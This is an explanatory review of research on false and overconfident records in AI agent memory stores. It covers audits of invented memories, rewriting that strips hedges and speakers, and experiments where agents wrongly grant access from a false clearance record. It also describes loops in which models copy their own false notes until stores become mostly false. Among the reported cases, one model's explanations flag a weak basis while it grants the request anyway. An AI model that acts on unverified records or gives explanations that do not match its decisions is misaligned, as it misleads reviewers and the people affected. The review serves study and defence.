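The same errors can give different error rates, depending on the denominator. Suppose the agent in the Harlow example makes 1,000 updates and writes five records in each. Of the 5,000 records, 100 are false, and these come from 80 of the updates. Staff then ask the agent 400 questions and get 40 wrong answers, 30 of them because of a false record. The error rate is 2% per record, 8% per update and 10% per answer, and mistakes in writing records cause 75% of the wrong answers.

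HaluMem scores extraction accuracy per stored record and question answering per answer. TrustMem's 0.01% is a rate per update, so an update with five invented records counts once. HaluMem's updating rate covers only the changes a system should have made, so it leaves out false changes to facts that had stayed the same. MemGuard's 97.7% is a share of errors and doesn't show how common those errors are.

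Even audits that count the same thing can disagree, because a record that seems invented when compared with one passage may be supported by another. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, checked 400 unedited records that memory systems wrote from LoCoMo and HaluMem conversations. They first compared each record with only the passages the system had cited for it, then searched the earlier conversation for more evidence. They found support for nearly 60% of the records that had seemed unsupported, but between 17% and 21% of all the records still lacked it.

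Faulty records typically joined true statements into a stronger claim. For example, "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" needs evidence of the move, the job and the connection between them. A system may also record a plan as something that has already happened, which is the same kind of error as losing hedges in consolidation. Liu and Zhao did not count earlier memories as independent evidence, so their test is stricter than TrustMem's on this point. They labeled each case using two model assessments and added a blinded decision when the two disagreed. They left cases unresolved when their limited search might have missed the evidence.

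An admission gate tests each record before the system stores it, and could in principle remove the unsupported fifth. Liu and Zhao tried three open models as the gate on the 391 records with a settled label, 78 of which were unsupported or contradicted. The gate let through 59% to 89% of the unsupported records, depending on the model and the method. Giving the models more of the conversation helped them keep valid records, but two of the three also accepted more false ones. A longer history contains more true details, which can make a false combination of them look well supported.

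### Memories from real ChatGPT accounts

All of these rates come from constructed tests. Dash, Das and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined memories from ordinary use. Eighty regular ChatGPT users donated chat histories they had obtained under European data protection law, which lets people request a copy of the data a company holds about them. Sixty-five of the histories contained memories, 2,050 in all. ChatGPT had saved 96% of these memories without any detectable request from the user.

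GPT-4o compared each memory with the user's messages and earlier memories. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. The last two groups contain about 185 memories, or roughly three for each person who had any. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", which GPT-4o rated as weakly supported. Two authors rated 50 sampled memories and agreed with GPT-4o 93.7% of the time.

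The true rate of invention could be lower than 4%, because some users had uploaded files that the judge could not see. In one case, ChatGPT saved a user's name after a request for a cover letter. The judge marked the name as unsupported, although it may well have been in the uploaded file. The true rate could also be higher, because the judge accepted earlier memories as evidence, so a false memory could support a later one. As with HaluMem, the amount of history mattered. GPT-4o's average rating on a five-point scale was 3.4 when it saw only the message that had triggered the memory and 4.25 when it saw everything.

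Dash and colleagues studied a chat assistant, whose memories are mostly about what the user has said. An agent that queries databases and books calls also writes notes about its own work, which can't be checked against the user's messages. Neither this audit nor the benchmarks measure how often such notes are made up in real use. The 4% is the most realistic figure here for memory systems in general, but the rate for an agent like Claudius may be very different.

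A low rate can still produce many false records, since agents write so often. If the supplier's agent saves 100 notes every working day, it will have about 25,000 after a year of 250 days. Suppose for simplicity that every note is a separate update. At TrustMem's rate of 0.01%, two or three of the notes would contain a hallucination, and the chance of having at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^25,000 ≈ 92%

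Its 0.14% corruption rate would add about 35 more. The 4% rate from the ChatGPT audit would produce 1,000 unsupported notes, and the 20% rate that Liu and Zhao found would produce 5,000. These totals assume that the rates apply to the agent's work and that nobody deletes or corrects any notes. They also count every note equally, although a false renewal date that appears in every monthly plan will do more damage than a false note that the agent never retrieves.

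## How rewriting turns a tentative remark into a stated fact

Audits of memory systems check whether the conversation supports a record. A record can pass and still mislead, because rewriting may keep a claim but drop the doubt attached to it. The Harlow client record, for example, kept the date from the agent's note but lost the "probably". Alex Kwon, an independent researcher, calls this loss "laundering". Judge models often miss it. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) asked two Claude models whether stored memories would mislead a later reader. Of 20 memories that a person had marked as misleading, Haiku 4.5 judged 14 not misleading and Sonnet 5 judged ten not misleading. Their usual explanation was that the memory had kept the core fact.

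An earlier preprint by Kwon, *Manufactured Confidence* (June 2026), follows such records through to the decisions that agents base on them.

### A wrong clearance on file

The task is small and artificial. An agent controls access to a company's resources, each of which requires one of four levels of clearance: viewer, editor, admin or owner. For every request, the agent compares the person's recorded clearance with the level required and answers grant, deny or escalate. It is supposed to escalate when it cannot reliably tell the person's clearance. Alice, an invented employee, is a viewer, but her stored record lists her as an admin. Granting her anything above viewer level is therefore a mistake, and Kwon could count these mistakes without a judge model.

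The tests used five models as the agent: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. In one series, a user mentioned in passing that Alice had become an admin the week before, and a memory product stored its version of the remark. In a later session, the agent read that record and decided five requests. Kwon compared Mem0, one of the products in the HaluMem tests, with LangMem, a similar product from the software company LangChain. A third store saved every turn word for word, with the speaker identified at the start.

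Mem0 and LangMem turned the remark into a stated fact in all ten trials, and the verbatim store never did. One Mem0 record reads "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." The user had only mentioned "last Friday" while chatting about a coffee machine, and the calendar date makes the record look more official than the original remark.

Kwon describes the remark as hedged, but the sentence printed in the paper's appendix contains no "probably" or "I think". The remark was casual and came from a user with no evident authority over clearances. The two products removed the speaker, which is what the scoring rule measured: a record counted as laundered if it asserted the clearance without a word such as "said", "noted" or "user". The verbatim store puts "user:" in front of every line, so it could not have failed this test. The ten trials are therefore good evidence that the products drop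 the speaker, but weak evidence that they drop a "probably". Kwon also ran Mem0 with four different models doing the extraction, but the five sentences in that check contained no hedges either.

Tests with real hedges gave a more mixed result. Kwon tried Zep, which stores facts as a graph with dates, on 12 invented subjects. Zep never turned "probably an admin" into a flat fact, but it did so with "rumor has it" in 11 cases, and it dropped the attribution from claims attributed to somebody in all 12. For *FACTWASH*, Kwon gave an unmodified copy of Mem0 ten pieces of hedged hearsay. It stored eight, and a word-matching checker flagged five of them. One rumour that Alice now had admin access became "Alice was promoted to admin around late July or early August 2026", although nobody had mentioned a date. Five out of eight is a rough figure, because about one in four of the checker's flags on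 real output is a false alarm and the checker misses hedges outside its word lists.

A larger study by a separate group found the same tendency in agents that write their own notes. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, ran 1,600 tasks with 16 models in two agent frameworks. In each task, a user made a questionable claim, the agent decided whether to save it, and the agent was then asked neutral questions in a new session. In 38.8% of the runs, the stored version gave the claim more authority than the user had, such as by turning an opinion into background fact. In 25.0%, it left out where the claim came from.

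### Which loss matters, the doubt or the speaker

To separate the two, Kwon removed the memory products and wrote the records by hand. Every record contained the false claim that Alice was an admin. Some gave the claim flatly, and others added a named source, a hedge, or both.

The rate of wrongful grants was 0.81 on all five models when the claim was asserted flatly. Attributing the claim to a user made almost no difference on four models and lowered the rate to 0.47 on Haiku. Falsely attributing it to the system of record did not change the rate. Adding "probably" to the claim lowered the rate to between 0.00 and 0.40.

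The figure of 0.81, shared by all five models, reflects the mix of requests in the test rather than a general level of risk. An agent that treats the record as true will wrongly grant editor and admin requests, rightly grant viewer requests, and refuse owner requests. It will do this every time, because Kwon ran the models at temperature 0, which makes their output close to deterministic. The rate then depends only on how many requests of each kind the test contains. The same behavior gave 0.85 in a smaller set of requests, and 0.67 when Kwon tried each level above viewer in turn, since the agent granted two of the three. The experiment therefore shows that all five models acted on a flat record, but a different mix of requests could have produced almost any rate.

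The comparisons between wordings are more informative because the requests stayed the same. The table shows how often requests were wrongly granted with several kinds of hedge.

| Model | Flat claim | "Probably", "may", "might" (mean) | "Unverified" and similar (mean) | Hearsay (mean) | "Reportedly" alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
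| GPT-4o mini | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.68 |

Of the three words in its column, "probably" did the least to stop models from granting requests. One model still granted 40% of requests after "probably" but averaged 13% across the three words, so "may" and "might" must have stopped nearly all of them. Hearsay wording was even less effective, and "reportedly" had no effect on four of the five models. Keeping such wording in a memory store is therefore an unreliable way to protect it. It is also the kind of wording that Zep most readily turned into stated fact.

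The models seem to have failed on "reportedly" for different reasons. Kwon read the explanations that came with the grants. GPT-4o mini's and Llama's explanations did not address the word in any of their 19 grants and treated Alice as an admin. Sonnet's explanations mentioned the weak basis for this in 18 of 19, but it granted the request anyway. A model's explanation isn't a reliable account of how it reached its decision, but a reviewer who saw only Sonnet's reasoning might have expected it to escalate.

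A bias towards granting requests would explain some of this more simply, so Kwon tested the opposite error, with a record that called Alice a viewer when she was an admin. All three models that read the flat version refused every legitimate request that the false record ruled out. When the record included "probably" or "rumor has it", Sonnet and Llama escalated instead of refusing, but GPT-4o mini still refused. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which an agent approves expenses against a budget. The rate of wrongful approvals was 0.38, again a constant determined by the requests, whether the figure was stated flatly, attributed to a user or credited to the system of record. Adding "probably" was much less effective in this task and made no difference on GPT-4o mini or Qwen.

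The five models were not the strongest available even when Kwon ran the tests. GPT-5.4, which Kwon added for comparison, granted only 5% of requests when the claim was hearsay and none when it was hedged with "probably", "may" or "might". A small open Qwen model granted requests about as often with any of the hedges as with the flat claim. Better models may therefore make more use of a hedge, but only if it is still in the store when they read it. Of the five original models, only Sonnet benefited from the verbatim store, where it escalated. The other four granted 72% of requests with both the verbatim store and Mem0.

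### A role that has lapsed

In another of Kwon's tests, the user's remark about Alice's promotion was true at the time, but she later lost the role and the memory system received no record of the change. The agent wrongly granted 69% of the requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem. When the user mentioned the reversal in the same session, the products recorded it and the agent wrongly granted none.

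LangChain's documentation helps explain the difference. By default, LangMem may update a stored memory that new information contradicts, but only if it receives that information. When a company withdraws someone's admin role, an administrator usually changes a directory entry, and no one tells the chat assistant. The Harlow record has the same weakness, since correcting the contract in a filing system doesn't change the note in the agent's memory.

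A user's grammar sometimes suggests that a fact may not last. "I am working at Corvida" sounds more temporary than "I work at Corvida". Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, tested whether models keep that hint when they store the fact. They gave three models matched pairs of statements that differed only in the form of the verb. In 210 of 381 pairs, the model stored the temporary form as the permanent one and kept the permanent form unchanged. The reverse never happened. Mem0, running on DeepSeek V4 Flash, made the temporary form permanent in 49 of 128 statements. It also deleted "for now" from 91 of 128 notes and "at the moment" from 104, usually leaving only a date. The date shows how old the fact is but not that the user considered it temporary.

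Once the hint is gone, no reader can recover it. Graphiti, the graph software behind Zep, removed the hint from 47 statements, and for 40 of them it wrote exactly the same sentence as for the permanent version. Where the verb form survived, models reacted to it very differently. Given a choice between using a remembered fact and asking the user to confirm it, GLM-5.2 went ahead without asking on 64% of the "works" notes and 40% of the "is working" notes. Kimi K2.6 leaned the other way, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 asked about every note at least a month old, and Gemma 4 31B never asked. Panthi and colleagues counted only how often the models asked, not how often the remembered fact turned out to be wrong.

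### Labels that mark a record as unverified

If rewriting removes doubt, a designer might add it back as a label. In Kwon's measurements, a passive "unverified" tag reduced errors, although the paper concludes that agents ignore it. In the Mem0 test, the tag cut the rate of wrongful grants from 0.72 to between 0.28 and 0.52, depending on the model. In the handwritten records, phrases such as "though this is unverified" cut the rate from 0.81 to 0.27 or less. In the budget task, a note that nobody had reconciled the figure cut the rate of wrongful approvals from 0.38 to 0.05 or less on every model.

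The tag had no effect in one task, where the agent carried a running total from step to step, probably because a label gives the agent no other number to use. An access agent can escalate when it doubts a record, but an agent keeping a running total still has to add the next item to the total it has.

The tag was also less effective on the rewritten records than on verbatim ones. With the tag, wrongful grants averaged about 0.37 on the two products and 0.17 on the verbatim store. Kwon attributes this to the tag sitting beside an assertion that still sounds certain, so a model can separate the two and act on the assertion. That fits the results, though the verbatim records differed in other ways, including the speaker's name.

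Mao and colleagues tested a broader version on one model, MiniMax-M3, in which the user tells the agent to treat every saved note as unverified. The share of sessions in which later answers still relied on the user's claim fell from 36.3% to 27.8% in one framework and from 37.9% to 29.4% in the other. This was a larger drop than when the user withdrew the claim in conversation or asked the agent to correct the note. They did not check whether the agent also relied less on correct notes.

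Kwon also tested the tag on correct records, where the agent should have decided the request itself. The tag made Haiku escalate 74% of these requests, Sonnet 42%, Llama 19%, GPT-4o mini 14%, and Qwen none. Haiku and Sonnet had been the best at heeding doubt in the handwritten records, but here they couldn't tell which warnings were deserved because every record carried the same tag. Tagging only unchecked records would be more useful, but the store would have to track which records had been checked.

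### Keeping the doubt in the sentence

Kwon prefers to prevent the loss of hedges when the memory is written, and added a line to the extraction prompt telling the model to keep any hedge or attribution and never to upgrade a tentative claim. On hedged hearsay, this cut wrongful grants from 0.45 to 0.10 and raised escalations from 0.35 to 0.70. Confident statements from an authoritative source stayed confident, and the agent decided those cases correctly without escalating. But such instructions don't work for every model. When Panthi and colleagues told models to preserve the user's tense, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3-8B stopped flattening it altogether, while GPT-OSS-20B and OLMo-2-32B got worse.

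A hedge that survives the first rewriting may not survive the next one. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) wrote 60 claims in two forms. One put the source and degree of certainty in brackets after the claim, and the other put them on separate lines under headings such as "SOURCE" and "CERTAINTY". A model then compressed eight notes into 25 words, or into 12, and a second reading of the compressed text showed whether the doubt was still there. On Haiku 4.5, it survived in 30.3% of the notes with headings and 14.4% of the bracketed ones, compared with 56.1% and 40.8% on Sonnet 4.5. Kwon then wrote 60 new claims and published a prediction before running them on Haiku, and the gap was almost the same.

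Making the bracketed note longer didn't help. Writing the source and the doubt as full sentences worked about as well as the labels did, as far as the test could tell. Full sentences are attractive because Kwon's earlier result suggests that agents respond better to a tentative sentence than to a tag beside a confident one. Nobody has yet tested the two steps together by heavily compressing a record and then having an agent use it to make a decision. The labels also failed on some claims whose sources disagreed, because a single "SOURCE" line had to hold both sources. Even with the better format, most of the Haiku notes and more than four in ten of the Sonnet notes lost the doubt.

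A more reliable approach is to keep the original words next to the summary. Panthi and colleagues had DeepSeek V4 Flash store 120 facts in two ways, as free text and as a record with separate fields for the user's words, a short version, the grammatical form and the date. The free text no longer marked 99 of the 120 temporary statements as temporary, while every record kept the user's wording. GLM-5.2 then treated temporary and permanent facts differently when it read the records, but almost the same when it read the free text. The test was exploratory, and most of the effect came from the user's words.

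Kwon's *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar idea to calculations. A model whose memory keeps a wrong conclusion without the work behind it repeats the wrong value confidently, while a model with an empty memory abstains. If the memory keeps the source values and drops the conclusion, the model can work out the answer again once someone points out the error. For Harlow Dental, that would mean storing the contract's start date and the empty renewal field. A model that read those on the second Monday might guess 12 months again, but the memory would at least show that the renewal field was empty.

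### Distrust, and a second source

One of Kwon's instructions eliminated wrongful grants. It told the agent that the record was known to be unreliable and must not be trusted, and to escalate any decision that depended on it. Every decision in the task depended on Alice's clearance, so the agent escalated every request. On all five models, it also escalated every request when the record was correct.

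The zero error rate therefore shows only that the models followed the instruction. An agent that escalates everything hasn't judged which records are wrong, so someone else has to. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 records in a store are false, which matches the rate of unsupported memories in the audit of ChatGPT accounts. If the agent uses each record once under this instruction, a person will have to review 960 correct records to catch the 40 false ones. After a few weeks, that person may well start approving records without looking.

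Kwon then gave the agent access to an identity directory with everyone's true clearance and told it to check the stored record against the directory before deciding. With this second source, the agent could again decide correctly which requests to grant and which to refuse. Kwon concludes that no decision should rest on a single memory.

Kwon built the directory to be always right, and it always had an answer. Real second sources can be wrong or incomplete. If the agent in the Harlow example had updated the customer database from its own notes, the database would contain the same false date, so checking it wouldn't expose the error. If the agent had not updated it, the renewal field would still be empty. An empty field doesn't contradict 9 November, so the agent would also need a rule for what to do when a fact is missing from the source that should contain it. This problem often arises with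 invented things, as the Village agents' search for their mailing list showed.

### From a user's remark to an agent's own guess

Kwon wrote all of the papers alone, using tasks with invented employees and budgets. The Mem0 comparison used ten trials, the wording tests used 72 requests per phrase, and the check of different extraction models used five sentences. Kwon's later work shows how much small sets of wordings can mislead. The first version of the labelled-notes experiment used ten claims and found almost no effect on two models. With 60 claims, the same models showed a gap of 15 points. *Explicit, Not Longer* lists nine claims that Kwon has withdrawn, including the initial finding of almost no effect.

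In these tests, the false statement came from a user, or from Kwon acting as one. A false statement that the agent made up itself may enter memory differently.

The results on how agents read records should carry over best to claims the agent invents. As with the Harlow date, a record that states a claim as fact reads the same wherever the claim came from. Changing the stated source in the wording tests also made little difference. So an agent will probably act on its own made-up claim, once recorded as fact, just as it acted on a user's. Marking records as written by the agent might have some effect, but these experiments did not test that. The reasoning about distrust also carries over, since it depends on the share of records that are false, not on who made them up.

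The results on rewriting apply only partly to hallucinated facts, because a rewriter can remove doubt only if someone expressed it. The Harlow note included "probably", and an instruction to preserve hedges might have kept that word. Sonnet's denial that Claude Mythos existed was confident from the start, so the later session would have read the same confident error even if the memory had recorded it exactly.

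Kwon's figures suggest that the second kind is common, at least in some settings. For *FACTWASH*, a model extracted memories from the published emails of the energy company Enron, and Kwon labelled 101 of them without knowing which ones the checker had flagged. Of the 29 bad ones, 27 were wrong, invented or inferred claims, and only two had lost a hedge or some other limit on a claim. For example, one email asked Lynn and Steve whether logistics could build a report, and the model stored "Lynn works with Steve in logistics". In conversations that Kwon had filled with hearsay, 11 of 20 bad records had lost the doubt expressed in the original. When Kwon labelled 40 of the email records again, only 70% of the labels matched the first round, so the exact counts could shift. But for most of the bad email records, there was no hedge for a better prompt to keep, and the checker cannot detect these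 errors because it looks for lost hedges.

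## What happens when an agent keeps reading its own false records

Once an invented claim appears in a store as fact, the agent may answer from it and save the answer as a new note. The Harlow agent did this once, when it noted that the call was booked ahead of the 9 November renewal. The new note seems to support the date, although the agent has learned nothing more about the contract. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind HaluMem, ran this cycle 150 times in a row on thousands of small test stores to find out what it leads to.

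### One question, asked 150 times

Each store covered one fact about an invented company, such as a figure of 68.91 million for Baldrix Holdings. It started with ten records. In the main experiment, one record gave the true figure and nine gave a false one that differed by a single digit. No model could have learned the answer in training, so a correct answer had to come from the store.

At each step, the software drew eight records at random, showed them to the model and asked a plain question about the figure. It then added the model's answer to the store as a new record. The software never deleted a record, so the store grew from ten to 160. The prompt included no warning that records might be wrong. The main tests used five open models with between 8 and 27 billion parameters.

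Chen and colleagues describe each model by its copy function, γ(φ), which is the probability that the model asserts a falsehood when a fraction φ of the records it has just retrieved assert one. With eight records, φ can take nine values, from 0/8 to 8/8. The team counted these rates from the logs instead of fitting a curve. The table gives some of the rates, measured on 44 topics that each began with 90% of their records false, and the number of stores that were mostly false at the end.

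| Model | 2 of 8 false | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | Mostly false at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 30 of 44 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 31 of 44 |
| Phi-4 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 32 of 44 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 36 of 44 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 44 of 44 |

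Gemma mostly gave the true figure even when six of the eight records contradicted it, but almost always gave the false one when seven did. Qwen3 began giving false answers with far fewer false records, although its first entry is based on only 16 answers. All five models started at the steep end of their curves because nine of the ten records in the store were false, so any eight drawn from it included at least seven false ones.

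### What the drift equation leaves out

The usual way to describe such a loop is with an equation for its average movement:

d*f*/d*t* = (*g*(*f*) − *f*) / *n*

The false share, *f*, is the fraction of records on the topic that are false, *t* counts steps, and *n* is the number of records in the store. The chance that the next answer is false is *g*(*f*), averaged over the possible draws from a store with that false share. The equation follows from counting records. A store of *n* records contains *nf* false ones. After one more step, it contains on average *nf* + *g*(*f*) false ones out of *n* + 1, so the share has changed by (*g*(*f*) − *f*)/(*n* + 1), which is almost the same as (*g*(*f*) − *f*)/*n* when the store is large. The false share therefore rises when the model's answers are false more often than the stored records are, and each answer changes the share less as the store grows.

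Chen and colleagues warn against expecting much from the equation. They write that a reader who deletes it "loses the notation and none of the results". The equation produces only one path from a given start, but stores with the same start ended up at opposite extremes. For four of the five models, it predicts that the false share will fall from a 90% start, yet most of those stores ended mostly false.

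Part of the problem may lie in how the equation averages the draws. It treats the eight records as independent, so a 90% false store would sometimes yield only five or six false ones. With Gemma's rates from the table, that gives a 0.80 chance of a false answer, which is below 0.90 and implies recovery. But in a real store of ten, the single true record turns up in eight draws out of ten and the other two draws are entirely false. The chance of a false first answer is then:

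0.8 × 0.93 + 0.2 × 1.00 ≈ 0.94

That is above 0.90, so Gemma's store should be expected to get worse at first.

Runs settle early. In 12 of the first 15, the false share had already moved toward its final outcome by step 2. Because *n* is in the denominator, each record changes the share less as the store grows, but this can't be why runs settle early, since the changes stay large enough for a store to reach either extreme until about step 49. Chen and colleagues don't explain the early settling.

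The copy function predicts more than the equation does if it is measured on enough topics. The team replaced each model with a simple program that gave false answers at the model's measured rates. With rates from three topics, the program predicted that 8.5% of Gemma's stores would end up mostly false. With rates from 44 topics, it predicted 61%. The actual figure on new topics was 68%. When the team measured the rates on half of the topics and predicted the results on the other half, the average error across the models was seven or eight percentage points.

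### Why the store never becomes entirely false

Because nothing leaves the store, the true record from the start is still there after 150 steps. Even if every answer is false, the false share can rise no higher than:

(160 − 1)/160 = 159/160 ≈ 0.994

In general the limit is one minus the number of original true records divided by *n*.

The surviving true record helps little. When an agent draws eight records at random from a store of 160, that record is among them only 5% of the time. Even then, the other seven are false, and the models in the table still gave the false answer at least 86% of the time. They would therefore give a true answer on fewer than one step in a hundred.

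At lower levels of contamination, though, the truth is easier to recover than a test score suggests. Chen and colleagues built stores that were 90% false and had four models answer from eight separate draws. Depending on the model, a single draw led to the right answer 13% to 23% of the time, but at least one of the eight draws led to it for 63% to 75% of the items. They conclude that false records made the answers inconsistent without destroying the information. An operator who doesn't know the right answer couldn't tell which reply was true, but disagreement among the replies could prompt a check. This would work less well on a store at the ceiling, where all eight draws would miss the true record about two-thirds of the time.

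### Nearly clean or nearly all false

The first batch of runs covered three topics with each of the five models, and every store started out 90% false. Eight of the 15 stores finished at most 31% false. The other seven finished at least 51% false, and six of those were above 90%.

The apparently even chance of recovery depended on the three topics. When Chen and colleagues ran the same models on 44 new topics, 173 of 220 stores ended mostly false, 39 finished at or below the earlier 31% mark, and eight fell in between. Gemma's stores had recovered on all three original topics, but 30 of its 44 new ones ended mostly false. In the larger batch, topic accounted for 58% of the variation in the final false share and model for only 6%. A developer who tested a memory system on three facts could easily misjudge its safety.

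The average is misleading too. The 220 stores ended 79% false on average, but only 18 finished within ten percentage points of that.

In two of Gemma's runs, the first draw contained seven false records and one true one, but the runs ended very differently. In one, Gemma first gave the true figure. The false share of the store dropped to 32% after about 20 steps and finished at 7%, with 148 true answers out of 150. In the other, Gemma gave the false figure at the first step and never gave the true one, and the false share finished at the ceiling.

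This split arises because each false record makes another more likely. As a control, the team simulated a model that gave the false answer 30% of the time, whatever it read. Of the 300 simulated stores, 113 finished between 35% and 50% false, while none of the first 15 real runs finished in that range.

Gemma's stores also often ended mostly false when they started less than 90% false. This happened to 10 of 20 stores that started with one false record in ten, 14 that started with three, and 15 that started with five. The result for one false record is surprising because Gemma's copy function gives only a 3% chance of a false answer when one of the eight retrieved records is false. A likely reason is that the function's estimates for few false records came from stores that had started 90% false and then recovered. Those stores would mostly cover topics on which Gemma already tended to give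 the true figure.

Contradictions among the false records did not help. Chen and colleagues started some stores with three different wrong figures. When each differed from the truth by one digit, 87% of the stores ended mostly false, and when the figures were of very different sizes, 97% did. The outcome depended on how many of the retrieved records were wrong, whether or not they agreed. Over time, the false figure that the model had copied first tended to replace the others.

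### Larger models and real facts

Among the five open models, the larger ones had done somewhat better, so before testing two commercial models, the team predicted in writing that fewer than half of the models' memory stores would end mostly false. Instead, 34 of 40 (85%) did. GPT-4o's stores ended mostly false on 14 of 20 topics and Claude Sonnet 4.5's on all 20. Neither model is a current flagship, and two models can't establish a trend, but the test gives no reason to think that a more capable model solves the problem.

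Sonnet's result doesn't necessarily show poor judgement either. The company is invented, so the store is the only evidence about it, and nine of the store's ten records agree. A careful person with the same records might well give the same answer. The damage comes from saving that answer as an eleventh record and treating it the same as the ten it was based on.

Models repeated false records less often when they could already answer the question correctly. Chen and colleagues took 36 places and their capitals from Wikidata, a public database, and planted a different real capital as the falsehood for each place. They first asked each question ten times with an empty store to test how well the model answered without records. When all eight retrieved records were false, the models repeated the falsehood 71.1% of the time in the third of cases where they had done worst on that test, and 41.1%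 of the time in the third where they had done best. When the questions were about invented companies, the models repeated the falsehood every time.

So prior knowledge helped, but the models still followed unanimous false notes in two out of five of the cases they knew best. Earlier studies of knowledge conflict, in which a text contradicts what a model learned in training, had found a similar dependence on prior knowledge. Longpre and colleagues (2021) substituted names in question-answering passages, and Xie and colleagues (2024) gave models constructed evidence against their own answers. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) and Mallen and colleagues (2023) linked how well a model knows a fact to how well its training data covered it. In those studies the researchers wrote the conflicting text, whereas here the model produced most of it.

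What the models already knew also changed how the full loop ended. When Granite and Ministral ran it on the capitals, starting from 90% false, about 17% of their 360 stores ended mostly false, compared with 76% for the same two models on invented companies. Starting from 10% false, the figure for the capitals was about 5%. The capitals are more realistic as facts but probably less realistic as memories, because agents mostly take notes on things like Harlow's contract, which was not in any model's training data.

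For stores that start mostly clean, Chen and colleagues also derive a threshold. If the false share *f* is small, a draw of eight records contains a false one about 8*f* of the time. If the model copies a lone false record with probability *c*, its next answer is false with a probability of about 8*fc*. When *c* is greater than 1/8, this exceeds *f* and the false share grows. The rule predicted the right direction of change in 353 of 360 runs on real facts, but the team measured *c* on the same runs, and predicting a decline every time could have been right in as many as 341.

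### Search that returns the same records

Most memory products rank records by similarity to the question, and few draw them at random. When 10% of the records were false at the start, switching from random draws to a similarity search cut the share of stores that ended mostly false from 0.533 to 0.033. When 90% were false at the start, the switch raised that share from 0.933 to 1.000.

The search could not tell true records from false ones, because it compares records with the question, which contains no figure. Both kinds received almost the same score, and the search returned the same eight records at every step. Random draws from a mostly clean store will occasionally include unusually many false records, which can start a run of bad answers. A fixed selection removes that risk, but it also removes the draws with unusually many true records, from which a mostly false store might recover.

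Chen and colleagues tested stores between these extremes by fixing some of the eight places and filling the others at random. Among stores that started 10% false, the share that ended mostly false was 0.45 with no fixed places, 0.15 with four, 0.20 with six and zero with eight. The rise from four to six is a difference of one store, since each group had 20 runs.

Keyword search can also favor old records over new ones. In a separate check of the search step alone, all the records on the topic tied, so the software returned the oldest. It retrieved only false records from a store of 80, even though 71 were true, because the nine false ones had been there first. If someone added a correction to such a store, the agent might never read it.

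### Fifteen true records, early or late

Grounding a store means adding a record from a source outside the agent's own output, such as a fresh reading from the customer database. In some stores, Chen and colleagues replaced 15 of the model's answers with true records over the 150 steps. One group of stores received them all at the start, another at regular intervals and a third at the end. The true records made up the same fraction of the final store in all three groups, so a rule based on that fraction would predict no difference between them.

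Arithmetic suggests otherwise. Adding one true record to a store with nine false ones out of ten lowers the false share from 0.90 to:

9/11 ≈ 0.818

In a store of 150 records with the same false share, 135 are false, and one true record lowers the share only to:

135/151 ≈ 0.894

Fifteen true records lower the false share to 9/25, or 0.36, in the small store, but only to 135/165, which is again 0.818, in the large one. Fifteen late corrections therefore shift the false share only as far as a single early one. After fifteen early corrections, the model also answers all later questions from a store that is mostly true.

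The experiment supported this. When the true records came at the start, three of 15 stores ended mostly false, compared with five when they came at regular intervals, six when they came at the end, and seven with no grounding. The benefit was smaller than the team had predicted, but the order was the same for all five models. Increasing the supply to 45 true records widened the gap between putting them first and putting them last. One store ended mostly false when they came first, and seven did when they came last, the same number as with no grounding.

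These groups used only three topics, so a test on 44 topics is a better guide to the size of the effect. The effect appeared there too, but it was smaller. With 45 true records, the final false share averaged 59% of its possible maximum when the true records came first and 77% when they came last.

In the Harlow agent's case, the renewal date was easiest to check on the first Monday, before any other note relied on it. An audit months later would have to add a correct note and also remove the wrong ones or make sure that the agent no longer retrieved them.

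### Gates that trust the majority

An admission gate could keep false answers out of the store. Chen and colleagues tested a simple one that saved the model's answer only if it agreed with the majority of the records just retrieved. When 10% of the starting records were false, the gate helped or did no harm in all five models, but when 90% were false, it made results worse in all five.

With one true record in the store, every draw of eight contains at least seven false ones, so the majority is always false. Under this rule, the gate rejects the true figure every time the model gives it and saves the false figure every time, so the store keeps gaining false records and can never gain a second true one.

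The gate also removed the differences between models. On seven further topics, the stores of three models ended up 73%, 75% and 93% false on average without the gate, and all three averaged 99.4% with it. A model such as Gemma, which sometimes answers correctly despite false records, could have made the store more accurate by adding those answers, but the gate discarded them.

Chen and colleagues don't extend this result to more elaborate gates. MemGuard, for instance, keeps facts, events and procedures apart, so a new record faces a different set of old ones. Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, propose a check on whether the source text supports a new fact. A model reads the source and rates the support from 0 to 1, and it does this *K* times. The gate admits the fact if the average is high enough:

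(*s*₁ + … + *s*ₖ)/*K* ≥ τ

They recommend five ratings and a threshold τ of 0.7. In their example, a source gives Alice's graduation year as 2012, but the candidate record gives 2015. Comparing the record with the source reveals the mismatch, which a gate that looks for relevant, new or recent information cannot detect.

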